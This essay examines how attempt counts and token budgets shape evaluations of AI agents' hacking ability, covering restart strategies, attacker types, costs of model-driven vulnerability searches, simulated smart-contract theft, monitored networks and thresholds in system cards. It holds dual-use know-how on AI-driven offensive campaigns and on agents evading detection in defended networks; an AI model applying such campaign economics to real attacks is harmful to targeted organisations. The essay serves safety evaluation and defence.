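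Liu and colleagues choose the session length by comparing a continuing session with independent retries. If the agent makes ten times as many independent attempts, the best of the larger set beats the best of the smaller one 10 times out of 11, a gain of 400 Elo points. A session should therefore continue as long as it gains more than 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens. For this task, the gain fell below that rate for the last time at 38 million tokens. They round 100/38 down to get the number of sessions, which would give two, but they report three. Three is the nearest whole number and did best of the six splits they tried.

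Liu and colleagues suggest that an agent commits early to one approach and then spends its remaining tokens refining it, even if another would have been better. A fresh session gives it another chance to choose. A hacking agent could similarly settle on the wrong weakness. However, a CTF normally gives no score for a nearly working attack, so a tester can't measure progress within an attempt in the same way.

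### Several submissions in one attempt

An agent can also submit another answer within the same attempt instead of starting over. It then keeps both what it has learned and any mistaken assumptions. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 submissions per attempt and encouraged the agent after each one to refine its answer or try a different approach. In one condition the agent was told whether its answer was correct, and in the other it was told only that the answer had been saved. The table shows the increase in success from the first submission to the last. The tasks again included no hacking.

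| Benchmark | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback | Submissions needed for 90% of the gain (without / with feedback) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 points | 25.2 points | 12 / 13 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 points | 16.0 points | 4 / 3 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 points | 15.7 points | 3 / 3 |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 points | 12.4 points | 14 / 5 |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 points | 7.5 points | 3 / 3 |

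Gains were larger with feedback on every benchmark, but the effect of feedback on eventual success was statistically clear only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. Some of the gain on Humanity's Last Exam may come from guessing, because an agent that learns it was wrong can try another short answer. Guessing helps much less when the answer is a long random flag.

The gains without feedback include correct answers that the agent later replaced. On TerminalBench, the agents needed 5 submissions to get most of the benefit with feedback and 14 without it.

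In the comparison between one attempt and ten, the long attempts could already submit more than one flag, so the gains from splitting the budget came on top of the gains from resubmission. On a test like Cybench's original version, where the first wrong flag ends the attempt, a long attempt loses this advantage, so retries should help more.

### Knowing when to start again

So far, the cap has been the same for every attempt. An agent could do better by abandoning only the attempts that are going badly. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured how much this could help on software repairs. They took 47 failed runs, resumed the agent from many points in each, and counted how often it still succeeded. The best time to restart is when a fresh run with the remaining budget is more likely to succeed than continuing.

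Restarting at the measured point raised expected success from 44% to 57%. Finding that point took an average of 331 extra runs per failed run, so the result shows how much good timing can help, but an attacker couldn't use the method. Having another model read the log and mark the first mistake takes less compute, but restarting there lowered expected success by 3 to 8 points. At about two thirds of the marked steps, the agent's chances of success had not fallen.

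Good timing also matters for only some tasks. In eight initial runs on each of 150 repair tasks, the agent solved 77 tasks every time and 28 tasks never. Shen and colleagues studied failures on the 21 tasks it solved two to six times.

The work a new attempt can reuse may matter more than when the attempt starts. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) describes a system that predicts when a software agent will fail and replaces its run early with a new one. The success rate rose from 66.6% to 71.8% when the new run could use the abandoned run's code changes, but only to 66.8% when it started from scratch.

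In *CTFExplorer*, Rani, Milner and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of this question on hacking tasks. They placed 40 vulnerable web services in one environment and ran a series of agents against each. When one agent ran out of money or stalled, the next received a summary of its findings and failures. They compared many agents with small budgets to a few with larger ones.

| Agents per target | GPT-5.2: solved | GPT-5.2: average cost per target | Opus 4.5: solved | Opus 4.5: average cost per target |
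|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10, starting with $0.15 each | 25 of 40 | $1.90 | 10 of 40 | $4.58 |
| Up to 7, starting with $0.30 each | 22 of 40 | $1.40 | 10 of 40 | $4.52 |
| Up to 4, starting with $1.00 each | 24 of 40 | $1.70 | 15 of 40 | $5.51 |

GPT-5.2 did about equally well in all three set-ups. Opus 4.5 did best with fewer agents that had larger budgets. This set-up cost 20% more in total than the one with the smallest budgets, but the cost per solved target fell from about $18 to $15. With the smallest budgets, Opus 4.5's agents averaged only seven turns each, which may have been too few to follow up an idea.

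This is weak evidence for longer attempts. The total budgets were not equal, agents could ask for more money, and a difference of five targets in a single run could be chance. "Solved" may also mean something looser than finding a correct flag, since GPT-5.2 found only seven correct flags in the main experiment.

Rani and colleagues also argue that adding agents rarely rescues a failing attack, because solved targets took one or two agents on average and unsolved ones took about four to nine. But the system adds an agent only after the previous one has failed, so hard targets would use more agents even if every new agent helped. In one of their examples, five agents in a row failed to get past a filter on a web server's commands. The sixth followed a suggestion left over from the fifth agent's attempt and captured the flag. All six agents together cost $4.05.

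## Which budget matches which attacker?

Splitting a budget into many attempts works only if the target is unchanged when each new attempt begins. This is always true of a CTF but not always of a company's network, so pass@k describes a real attack only under certain conditions. Wei and colleagues name three: the attacker needs a verifier (any check that shows whether an attempt worked), a success must be valuable enough to justify the failures, and the target must return to its starting state after each attempt. A fourth condition is that failure carries no penalty. For example, the owner of a web server may record the attacker's address and call the police after a failed attack, even though the server itself may be unchanged.

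### Resettable and live targets

A resettable target is one that the attacker can copy or restore, so failed attempts leave no trace. For example, someone looking for a flaw in a PDF reader can install it on their own computer and crash it a thousand times. Every attempt starts from the same program, and the developer never learns about them.

A live target records failed attempts and may react to them. If a login page locks an account after five wrong passwords, the sixth guess fails even if it is correct. The pass@k formula would still raise the estimated chance of success with every further guess.

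Wei and colleagues allow only one attempt at any live target. This is a simplification, since even the login page allows five guesses. It can also be hard to tell live targets from resettable ones. They class a login page with a lockout as live, but they class the QakBot malware's password guessing against network services as resettable. The two attacks differ mainly in whether the service counts failures.

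A live target can also change in the attacker's favour. In RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, one AI model built on another's progress on the same system, which saved time and money. An attacker who steals a password in a failed attempt can start the next attempt with it.

Attackers can sometimes make a resettable copy of a live target, practise on it as often as they like, and then attack the real system once. This is easiest with smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that hold and move money, because their code and balances are public and anyone can run a local copy of the blockchain.

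Much of a network intrusion can't be rehearsed in this way. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, the security researcher Sean Heelan lists moving between machines, keeping access and taking data out as examples. The attacker has to do some of the searching inside the real network, where one wrong action can end the operation.

### Verifiers outside a CTF

Real software has no flag to confirm that an attack worked, but some attacks can be checked almost as well. A memory error can crash a program, and a standard tool detects the error reliably. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Claude Opus 4.6 sent Firefox's developers 112 bugs checked in this way, and all of them were real.

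A script can also check whether an exploit works. Heelan had agents attack QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript and has no way to open network connections. The test script confirmed an exploit by waiting for a connection that only a successful attack could produce.

Other flaws have no such test. A login function that lets in the wrong user doesn't crash, and a checker can't detect the mistake without knowing who should have had access. Carlini and colleagues say their near-perfect validation doesn't extend to logic bugs of this kind.

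Agents do worse without a clear sign of success. In Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, agents without one reported more false positives, exaggerated minor findings and struggled to tell useful access from noise. A CTF score for many attempts therefore depends on a verifier, which an attacker may have to build or replace with a person who reads every report.

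### Four attackers

The table compares four kinds of attacker. A single operation can combine several, for example when a state finds a flaw in its own copy of a program and then exploits it in a monitored network.

| Attacker | Chances to retry | Main limit | Suitable measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug hunter with the source code | Unlimited, on a private copy | Money, and time to check reports | pass@k with a high k and a large budget per attempt |
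| Criminal trying many weakly defended organisations | Few per target, but many targets | Cost per target | pass@1 times the number of targets |
| Intruder in a monitored network | Until someone notices | Detection | pass@1, with detection counted as failure |
| State with large funds | Many on copies, few on the real target | What the best model can do, and secrecy | The high end of the capability curve |

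Anthropic argues that real attackers are rarely limited to the $2 per task that CyberGym's leaderboard allows. This is convincing for the bug hunter and the state, who can spend thousands of dollars on one valuable target. It is less convincing for the criminal, who has to pay for each of many targets. The smart contract search described below barely made a profit, even though it cost only $1.22 per target.

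### The bug hunter with the source code

Several researchers have published the number of runs they used in a real search for flaws. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, Heelan (2025) describes running OpenAI's o3 on the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. The model had no tools. It received the code and a prompt to look for one type of memory error, and replied with a report.

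Heelan first tested whether o3 could find a flaw he had already found by hand. Given about 3,300 lines of code, o3 found it in 8 of 100 runs. It reported no bug in 66 runs and produced 28 false positives. (These figures add up to 102, perhaps because some runs produced more than one report.) Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in none.

If each run has an 8% chance of finding the flaw, a bug hunter would need 36 runs for a 95% chance of finding it. Those runs would produce about three correct reports and ten false ones. Unlike Heelan, who knew the answer, the bug hunter would have to check all of them. At invented prices of $1 per run and $50 of an expert's time per report, the runs would cost $36 and the checking about $650. Without an automatic verifier, a search can therefore cost far more than its tokens.

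Heelan then gave o3 about 12,000 lines of code. It found the known flaw in only 1 of 100 runs, but another run reported a similar, previously unknown flaw. Heelan estimated the signal-to-noise ratio at about 1 to 50, which fits two useful reports in 100 runs. A test with ten runs would probably have missed both flaws.

Carlini and colleagues ran larger searches with Mythos Preview. Each run took place in an isolated container with the program and its source code, and the agent could execute the program to test its ideas. The table compares these searches with Heelan's.

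| Search | Runs | Cost | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux file sharing, 3,300 lines, o3 | 100 | Not published | Known flaw in 8 runs | Heelan |
| Linux file sharing, 12,000 lines, o3 | 100 | Not published | Known flaw in 1 run, and one new flaw | Heelan |
| OpenBSD operating system, Mythos Preview | About 1,000 | Under $20,000 | A 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash machines remotely, and several dozen other findings | Carlini and colleagues |
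| FFmpeg video software, Mythos Preview | Several hundred | About $10,000 | A 16-year-old flaw and several others | Carlini and colleagues |
| Linux kernel, Mythos Preview | Several thousand | Not published | Exploits for users already on the machine, but none that worked remotely | Carlini and colleagues |

The run that found the main OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50. Carlini and colleagues warn that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known which run would succeed. An attacker would have had to budget closer to the full $20,000 for all the runs.

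These searches also differ from the independent attempts that pass@k assumes. The model first rated each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting bug. Each agent then focused on a different file, starting with the most promising. This makes agents less likely to find the same bug, but it leaves less promising files for later runs. The success rate over the first hundred runs would probably overestimate the rate for the next hundred.

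Turning a flaw into an exploit adds to the cost of finding it. In the QuickJS experiment, Heelan gave agents based on Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 ten runs each, with a limit of 30 million tokens per run. A run that reached the limit cost about $30 with Opus 4.5. The agents produced more than 40 exploits across six scenarios with different defences and goals.

The hardest scenario needed a larger budget. GPT-5.2 solved it after 50 million tokens and just over three hours, at a cost of about $50. Heelan ran four agents in parallel, so he put the true cost closer to $150. The models were still making progress when his budget ran out. But QuickJS has at most a tenth of the code of the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox, so the same budget might be much less effective against those engines.

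The Linux result shows that running a model many times doesn't guarantee success. Mythos Preview found several kernel flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but Linux has several layers of defence, and thousands of scans produced no remote exploit.

### The criminal with many targets

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who wants the largest total profit from many targets and doesn't care which of them he or she compromises. Failed attempts matter little to such an attacker as long as they are cheap.

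Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of breaking into each organisation and each attempt costs $10. One attempt at each of 1,000 organisations costs $10,000 and gives about ten successes, or $1,000 per success.

This holds even if some organisations are more vulnerable than others. The agent might have a 1% chance against each of the 1,000 organisations, or it might always succeed against ten and never against the other 990. One attempt at each gives about ten successes either way, and only retries would distinguish the two cases. A criminal with a long list of targets can move on instead of retrying, so pass@1 is the more useful score here.

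The average also doesn't depend on whether the attempts are independent, but the range of outcomes does. If they are independent, about 95% of such campaigns have between 5 and 16 successes. Suppose instead that all 1,000 organisations use the same remote-access program, and there is a 10% chance that the agent can exploit it. If it can, it gets into a tenth of the organisations, because the others have extra protection; otherwise it gets into none. The average is still ten successes, but 90% of campaigns have none and the rest have about 100.

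This uncertainty can benefit a criminal who watches the results. After 50 failures in a row, the program is almost certainly not exploitable, since an agent that could exploit it would have had a 99.5% chance of at least one success by then. If the criminal gives up then, each hopeless campaign costs $500 instead of $10,000, and the average cost per success falls from $1,000 to about $145.

Defenders can also make attempts dependent on each other. If the first victims report the attack and everyone else installs a fix by the 200th attempt, the original campaign yields about two successes instead of ten.

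In October 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues ran a similar search in simulation. They selected 2,849 recently launched smart contracts with no known flaws and at least $1,000 available to trade, and had GPT-5 attack a copy of each contract once. The runs cost $3,476 in total and found two exploitable flaws, or $1,738 per flaw. The exploits were worth $1,847 on average, for an average profit of $109.

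Two successes are too few to establish that the attack is profitable, because the long-run cost per success could plausibly be anywhere from about $480 to $14,000. The profit figure also leaves out the time of the people who built and ran the agent. Other attackers were looking for flaws too, and four days after the agent found one, someone else used it on the real contract and took about $1,000.

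Xiao and colleagues expect these searches to become cheaper. The median number of tokens needed for a successful exploit fell by 70% over four generations of Claude models, so they conclude that an attacker can get 3.4 times as many exploits for the same money. That conclusion doesn't follow for a search where 2,847 of the 2,849 runs failed, because the successful runs made up very little of the cost. Reducing the cost of failed runs would help much more, as would better models or a better way to choose targets. Xiao and colleagues suggest that attackers could filter contracts by their code and history.

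### Simulated theft with eight attempts

Xiao and colleagues also created SCONE-bench, a test based on 405 smart contracts that real attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. An exploit counts only if the agent's balance rises by at least 0.1 units of the blockchain's own currency. With eight attempts per contract, ten models together exploited 207 contracts and took a simulated $550.1 million.

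Cheng and colleagues ran a newer version in 2026 with 12 exploits reported after the models' training data ended. Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12 within eight attempts each, taking a simulated $35 million. The next-best model took about $20 million.

Scoring the best of eight attempts is reasonable here, because an attacker can practise on a copy of the blockchain and use only the most profitable exploit on the real one. But the totals don't predict a criminal's income. Every contract in the test had a flaw that someone had already exploited, whereas the agents in the wider search found only two vulnerable contracts among 2,849. A few large thefts also make up most of the totals. Among the contracts in the original test that attackers had exploited after the models' training data ended, two accounted for 92% of the money.

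### When nobody says where to look

Wiz, a cloud security company, and Irregular tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on ten websites with flaws modelled on real incidents. The agents solved nine, at a cost of less than $10 per success, including failed attempts. Companies had paid bounties of $2,000 to $27,500 for some of the real flaws behind the solved challenges, so retrying seems easily worth the money.

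Each agent in the main test knew which website to attack. In another test, Wiz Research and Irregular gave agents only the domain that hosted all the challenges. These agents jumped between sites, tested superficial problems and often failed to follow up promising leads. They solved fewer challenges than in the main test, and the cost per success was 2 to 2.5 times as high.

Applying this to the invented campaign would raise the cost per success from $1,000 to between $2,000 and $2,500. The real increase could be much larger, because every website under the test domain had a planted flaw. In the smart contract search, most of the money went on contracts where the agent found nothing, and a success cost more than 1,400 times as much as an average run.

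A real incident shows how much the starting point can matter. One of Wiz's customers had a compromised server that showed visitors only an error page. Researchers gave an agent three directories that an initial scan had found on the server. In about an hour, the agent made roughly 500 tool calls and tried several sophisticated attacks on those directories, but none worked. A human investigator then scanned for a much longer list of possible directories and, in about five minutes, found an exposed administration page with a default password.

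This is a single case, and the comparison isn't entirely fair because the human had already watched the agent fail and used a larger list. But a larger budget might not have helped this agent, which kept varying the same ideas instead of looking elsewhere.

### The intruder in a monitored network

For an intruder, each failed attempt carries a risk of discovery. Let $s$ be the chance that an attempt succeeds before anyone notices, and $d$ the chance that defenders notice it and shut the intruder out for good. Otherwise the attempt fails unnoticed and the intruder can try again. If these chances stay the same, the probability of success within $k$ attempts is

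$$\frac{s}{s+d}\left[1-(1-s-d)^k\right]$$

If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and a 30% chance of detection, ten attempts give a 25% chance of success. The usual pass@10 formula gives 65%. Even unlimited attempts would not raise the chance above 25%, because detection ends the operation. Wei and colleagues' rule of one attempt fits the case where defenders notice every failure.

Longer attempts can also increase the risk that defenders stop the attack. If each action has a 1% chance of triggering an effective response, an agent has a 37% chance of avoiding one for 100 actions but less than a 1% chance for 500. A higher turn cap could therefore raise the success rate in an undefended test while encouraging behaviour that would fail in a defended network.

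Wiz Research and Irregular consider four or five runs unlikely to trigger alarms, and count challenges as solved even if agents succeeded in only 30% to 60% of runs. But a run can contain hundreds of requests, as in the agent's hour on the compromised server, so the number of attempts is a poor measure of how visible an attack is.

AISI says its cyber ranges lack active defenders and defensive tools, and that agents face no penalty for actions that would trigger alerts. Mythos Preview's complete attacks on The Last Ones therefore show that it can take over a small, weakly defended network once it has access, but not how it would do against a well-defended one. AISI plans to test agents on ranges with monitoring and real-time responses, and RAND also wants offensive tests to include active defenders.

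In AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, agents attacked a separate copy of the institute's own research platform that had the same monitoring as the real one. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced system flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to take on other users' credentials. The same agent's chance of success could therefore be high or low depending on which system the defender had installed.

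### Exploits that get only one try

An attacker can often make many attempts at developing an exploit but only one at using it. Cheng and colleagues point out that reliability therefore matters a great deal for exploits that people buy and sell. If an exploit crashes the target instead of taking control, the target's owner may investigate and fix the flaw.

For a simple model, let $p$ be the chance that one development attempt produces a working exploit, and $r$ the chance that the finished exploit works the first time on the real target. With $k$ development attempts, the chance of success is

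$$r\left[1-(1-p)^k\right]$$

If each development attempt has a 10% chance of producing an exploit, 50 attempts will almost certainly produce one. But if that exploit works only 60% of the time, the attack has a 60% chance of success. Further development attempts help only if they produce a more reliable exploit.

An attacker with a good copy of the target can run an exploit many times to measure its reliability, and an agent can use the same method to make the exploit more reliable. Publicly known exploits for one flaw in V8 succeeded only some of the time, but Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. A test that requires only one success would score both kinds of exploit equally.

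### The state with large funds

A state can pay for many of the longest attempts, so the high end of the capability curve is the relevant part. Much smaller organisations can easily afford even the 100 million tokens per attempt used in AISI's range tests.

In July 2026, AISI published prices for 100-million-token runs on its cyber ranges. The open-weight models cost less than the closed ones, by a factor of about 70 in the most extreme case.

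| Model | Weights | Price of a 100-million-token run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | Closed | About $85 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | About $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Open | $1.19 |

These are estimates based on the developers' advertised prices. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so its own costs may have differed.

An early estimate was far higher. According to Crosley (2026), in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*, the writer Drew Breunig priced a 100-million-token run of Mythos Preview at $12,500. He applied the output price, $125 per million tokens, to the whole budget. But most tokens in a long run are input, because the model rereads its history at every turn, and input cost $25 per million. Crosley instead multiplied the $85 for Opus by five, the ratio of the two models' list prices, and got a few hundred dollars. At $425 per run and three completions in ten attempts,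 each completed attack by Mythos Preview would cost about $1,400.

None of the models that AISI priced completed The Last Ones, so we can't calculate a cost per success from their low prices. DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5. If it had a 0.3% chance of completing the range, a success would cost only about $400, but ten attempts would all fail 97% of the time. Its chance could also be zero, in which case no number of runs would produce a success.

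An open-weight model, Kimi K3, has since completed the range. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that it succeeded in one of ten attempts with 100 million tokens each. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models. If its runs cost as much as GLM-5.2's, a success would cost about $460 on average, but with only one success in ten attempts, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about $100 to $18,000.

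Heelan and the programmer antirez disagree about how far money can replace capability. Heelan thinks the number of tokens a state or group can use over time will soon limit its hacking more than the number of hackers it employs. Antirez argues that better models, and earlier access to them, will matter more than extra computing power. When he tried weak models on the OpenBSD flaw, they reported suspicious pieces of code without working out how the pieces combined into an attack.

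In the tests, larger budgets helped strong models complete tasks they had previously failed, while some weaker models stopped making progress early. A state could have both a large budget and a strong model, since it can pay for long runs and may have access to models the public can't use. Scores from public models may therefore underestimate what a state could do, even at the largest budgets tested.

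### Defenders can buy attempts too

A software company can run the same searches on its own code before attackers do. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Breunig, 2026) describes finding exploits as a clearly defined search problem whose answers can be verified. Willison (2026) quotes Breunig's conclusion that defenders must spend more tokens finding exploits than attackers will spend using them.

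How much more depends on the number of flaws. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and each run by either side has a 1% chance of finding any particular one. The defender makes $D$ runs and fixes everything they find, and the attacker then makes $A$ runs. The chance that the attacker finds a particular flaw that the defender missed is

$$(1-0.01)^D\left[1-(1-0.01)^A\right]$$

The table shows the results if the attacker makes 100 runs and the flaws are independent.

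| Defender's runs | Attacker finds a particular flaw | Attacker finds at least one of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 23% | 93% |
| 300 | 3% | 27% |
| 500 | 0.4% | 4% |

In this example, a defender who does the same number of runs as the attacker is at high risk, because the attacker needs only one flaw that the defender missed. Doing five times as many runs as the attacker reduces the risk to 4%. The defender would need even more runs if the attacker had a better model, or one that tended to find different flaws.

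A defender's runs can protect every user of the software, so many organisations can share the cost. The defender also knows the system and has the source code, which a remote attacker may not have. In AISI's exercise on its own platform, one model found a five-step attack for less than £150 in tokens, and the whole two-week project used less than £1,000.

Staff time was the larger burden. Reviewing the source code took the least effort to set up and produced the most reports of serious flaws, but many of the flaws were less serious than reported or not exploitable at all. AISI's most experienced engineers had to sort through the reports. A defender without a good verifier therefore has the same problem Heelan had with o3, and must also repair the real flaws.

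Fixing vulnerabilities can take much longer than finding them. When Carlini and colleagues published their results in April 2026, developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found. The researchers expect AI to favour defenders in the long run, as earlier automated testing tools did, but say that attackers could have the advantage at first.

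## How large a budget does a safety decision need?

Before releasing a model, developers test whether its hacking ability has crossed a threshold they set in advance, and use the result to decide which safeguards it needs. OpenAI has two such thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it removes obstacles to hacking on a large scale, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. It reaches "Critical" if it can develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. Neither definition specifies a number of attempts or a budget, so whether a model crosses a threshold can depend on the budget testers choose.

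AISI describes a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If the threshold were a 20% success rate, the model would exceed it only with a cap above about 14 million tokens.

In a test described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), security experts gave Astra the goal of attacking a web browser and supervised it without offering ideas. Astra could use up to 64 subagents. After 29 hours, it ran its own code outside the browser's sandbox, but on a build that lacked some of the released version's protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the exploit to the official release. In a separate test, it exploited the kernel of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI rated Astra as Critical. A 24-hour limit would have been long enough for the kernel exploit but not the browser exploit.

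Irregular also tested Astra on real software and hardware and saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular used different targets and a different set-up, so the budget is only one possible reason its results differed.

A model that fails a task may have failed only because its budget was too small, whereas a success is valid evidence at any budget. Testers therefore need large budgets mainly when they want to conclude that a model is below a threshold.

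### What a series of failures can rule out

The highest success rate compatible with $n$ failures at 95% confidence is the $p$ for which $(1-p)^n$, the chance that all $n$ attempts fail, is 5%:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Ten failures in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%. An attacker who can make 1,000 independent attempts needs a success rate of only 0.3% per attempt for a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The table shows which success rates testers can rule out on one task, assuming each attempt costs $10.

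| Attempts, all failed | Cost of the test | Highest compatible success rate | Chance that an attacker with 1,000 attempts succeeds at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $100 | 26% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | $1,000 | 3.0% | Over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | $10,000 | 0.30% | 95% |
| 10,000 | $100,000 | 0.03% | 26% |

Testers need about as many failures as an attacker has attempts to rule out a 95% chance that the attacker succeeds, and about 28 times as many to rule out a 10% chance. If the attacker has 1,000 attempts, ruling out a 10% chance would take about 28,000 failures, which at $10 each would cost about $280,000 for a single task.

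These limits are the highest rates that the failures can't rule out, and the true rate may be far lower or zero. They assume that the attacker can retry freely and recognise a success.

Pooling failures from many tasks gives a tighter limit, but only on the average success rate. If a model failed all five attempts at each of 71 tasks, that average would be below about 0.84%. For any one of those tasks, however, five failures rule out only rates above 45%, which matters if a single exploit would be enough to cause serious harm.

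EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed AISI's Zero Energy range 11 times before an infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth attempt, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. If Sol also had 12 attempts, its success rate could be as high as 22%, which would give an attacker with ten attempts a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. Astra's 11 successes imply a rate of at least 76%, so chance can't explain the difference between the two models. But Sol's failures don't show that it is harmless on this kind of network.

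The calculation accounts only for chance variation. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that a set-up error gave the model a head start on the range, and more attempts with the same error would not have corrected for it. Even so, Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to reassess their resilience.

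### Attempts and caps in system cards

In 2025, OpenAI's pass@12 and Anthropic's 30-attempt scores on CTFs approximated what a persistent attacker could achieve on a target that can be reset between attempts, so they were suited to deciding whether a model is below a threshold. But the attempt counts were small enough to miss rare successes. A model that solves a task 0.3% of the time would fail all 30 attempts about 91% of the time.

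By April 2026, Anthropic was reporting pass@1 for some of the same tests. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview used ten attempts per Cybench task to estimate pass@1 more precisely. Pass@1 measures the expected success rate on a single try, and a persistent attacker would do at least that well. A low score therefore can't show that safeguards are unnecessary, although a high one can support adding them. Mythos Preview solved every Cybench task on every attempt, so counting the best of several attempts would not have raised its score.

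The number of attempts matters again on harder tests, such as ExploitBench, ExploitGym, OSS-Fuzz and Firefox 147. Earlier models often failed single attempts on such tasks. Anthropic reported results for Claude Mythos 5.1 on these tests in September 2026.

The table shows the attempts and caps that OpenAI describes in its two system cards from the summer of 2026.

| Test | System card | Attempts and scoring | Cap on each attempt |
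|---|---|---|---|
| Internal CTFs | GPT-5.6 | Not stated | Not stated |
| CVE-Bench | GPT-5.6 | 3, scored as pass@1 | Not stated |
| ExploitBench | GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra | 5, with results pooled | Not stated |
| ExploitGym | GPT-5.6 | Not stated | Two hours and six hours |
| ExploitGym | GPT-6 Astra | Not stated | Tokens (number not stated), no time cap |
| SRE-Bench | GPT-6 Astra | pass@1 and pass@4 | Not stated |

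GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.7% on a set of 63 CTF tasks. No whole number of solved tasks gives that percentage, so OpenAI probably averaged several attempts or left some tasks out.

OpenAI explains its choice of pass@1 only for CVE-Bench. Its experts consider the flaws relatively simple, and the company wants to know whether a model finds them consistently, because consistency affects an attacker's costs and risk of detection. But pass@1 can't distinguish a model that always finds the same third of the flaws from one that finds every flaw a third of the time. OpenAI could also use the three runs to report pass^3, the share of flaws found in all three, which would be about 33% for the first model and 4% for the second.

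Pooling five attempts on ExploitBench suits an attacker who develops exploits on a private copy and needs only one success. Astra's pooled score was 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. OpenAI suspects that familiarity with old flaws inflated the score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then remembered one from another year and used that instead. Changing the budget can't correct for this, so OpenAI built a version of the benchmark with flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff.

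The Astra card describes all such results as a lower bound, because longer runs or better scaffolds could reveal more. This caveat matters little for Astra, because OpenAI had already rated it Critical, but much more for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI judged to be below Critical. Sol had failed to produce a complete exploit in VulnLMP, where some campaigns lasted several days. The card doesn't give the number of campaigns, tokens or dollars, so readers can't calculate what those failures rule out.

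OpenAI defended that decision mainly by explaining why Sol failed. It says Sol searched widely enough but misjudged which leads deserved more work and had trouble turning crashes into control of the program. This is stronger evidence than a count of failures, because a model with a consistent weakness may gain little from more attempts. However, judgement can vary from one attempt to the next, and a success rate of one in several hundred would look much like a consistent weakness in a few campaigns.

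OpenAI then applied the same conclusion to two smaller models, Terra and Luna, because they scored lower on tests such as the CTFs. That is reasonable if all three models share Sol's weakness. But smaller models usually cost less per token, so an attacker can buy more attempts with the same money. A comparison at equal cost would test the conclusion better than one at equal effort.

Developers also rarely publish the score that would have led to a different decision. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objects to Anthropic's biology assessment on these grounds, asking what higher score would have crossed the threshold. He thinks most of the resulting decisions are good, but that they depend on judgement. The objection applies equally to hacking tests. If a developer fixes neither the score nor the budget in advance, it can adjust either after seeing the results.

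### Raising the budget until results stop improving

Wei and colleagues recommend raising the number of attempts and turns until performance stops improving. This is a sensible minimum, but performance can stop improving before the model reaches the limit of its ability.

No model AISI had tested could complete The Last Ones within 10 million tokens. With that cap, testers could have gone from one attempt to a hundred, seen a completion rate of zero throughout, and taken the flat result as a sign that they had tested enough. Testers need to raise the number of attempts and the budget per attempt together, because setting one too low can hide the effect of raising the other.

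A flat curve can also hide rare successes. Suppose an agent takes a test of 36 tasks. It always solves 20, has a 1% chance per attempt on each of another ten, and can't solve the remaining six. The second and third attempts each add an average of only 0.1 solved tasks, so a tester would probably stop. An attacker who made 300 attempts at each task could expect to solve nine or ten of the ten tasks with a 1% chance.

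McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting success across a range of budgets. Readers can then find the score at the budget that fits a particular attacker and see whether success was still rising at the cap. But OpenAI counts only output tokens in its curves for ExploitGym, while AISI counts total tokens, so readers can't put the two sets of results on the same scale.

A curve of scores against compute doesn't determine how high the cap should be. AISI is working to define "minimum informative budgets" to distinguish a model that lacks a skill from one that ran out of tokens. It would set these budgets by checking whether more compute still gets a model further.

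This check has two weaknesses for safety decisions. A task with a 20% success rate would usually fall outside a model's reach as McFadyen and colleagues define it, even though an attacker would need only five attempts on average. Reach can also stay flat and then rise again, as it would on The Last Ones if testers counted only complete attacks. Counting completed steps would help, because partial progress could show that a larger budget was worth trying.

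Evaluators also have to remeasure the minimum informative budget for each new model. AISI found that the latest models it tested reached higher scores with more than 100 million tokens, so a budget that was large enough for older models may now be too small.

### Forecasting expensive runs from cheap ones

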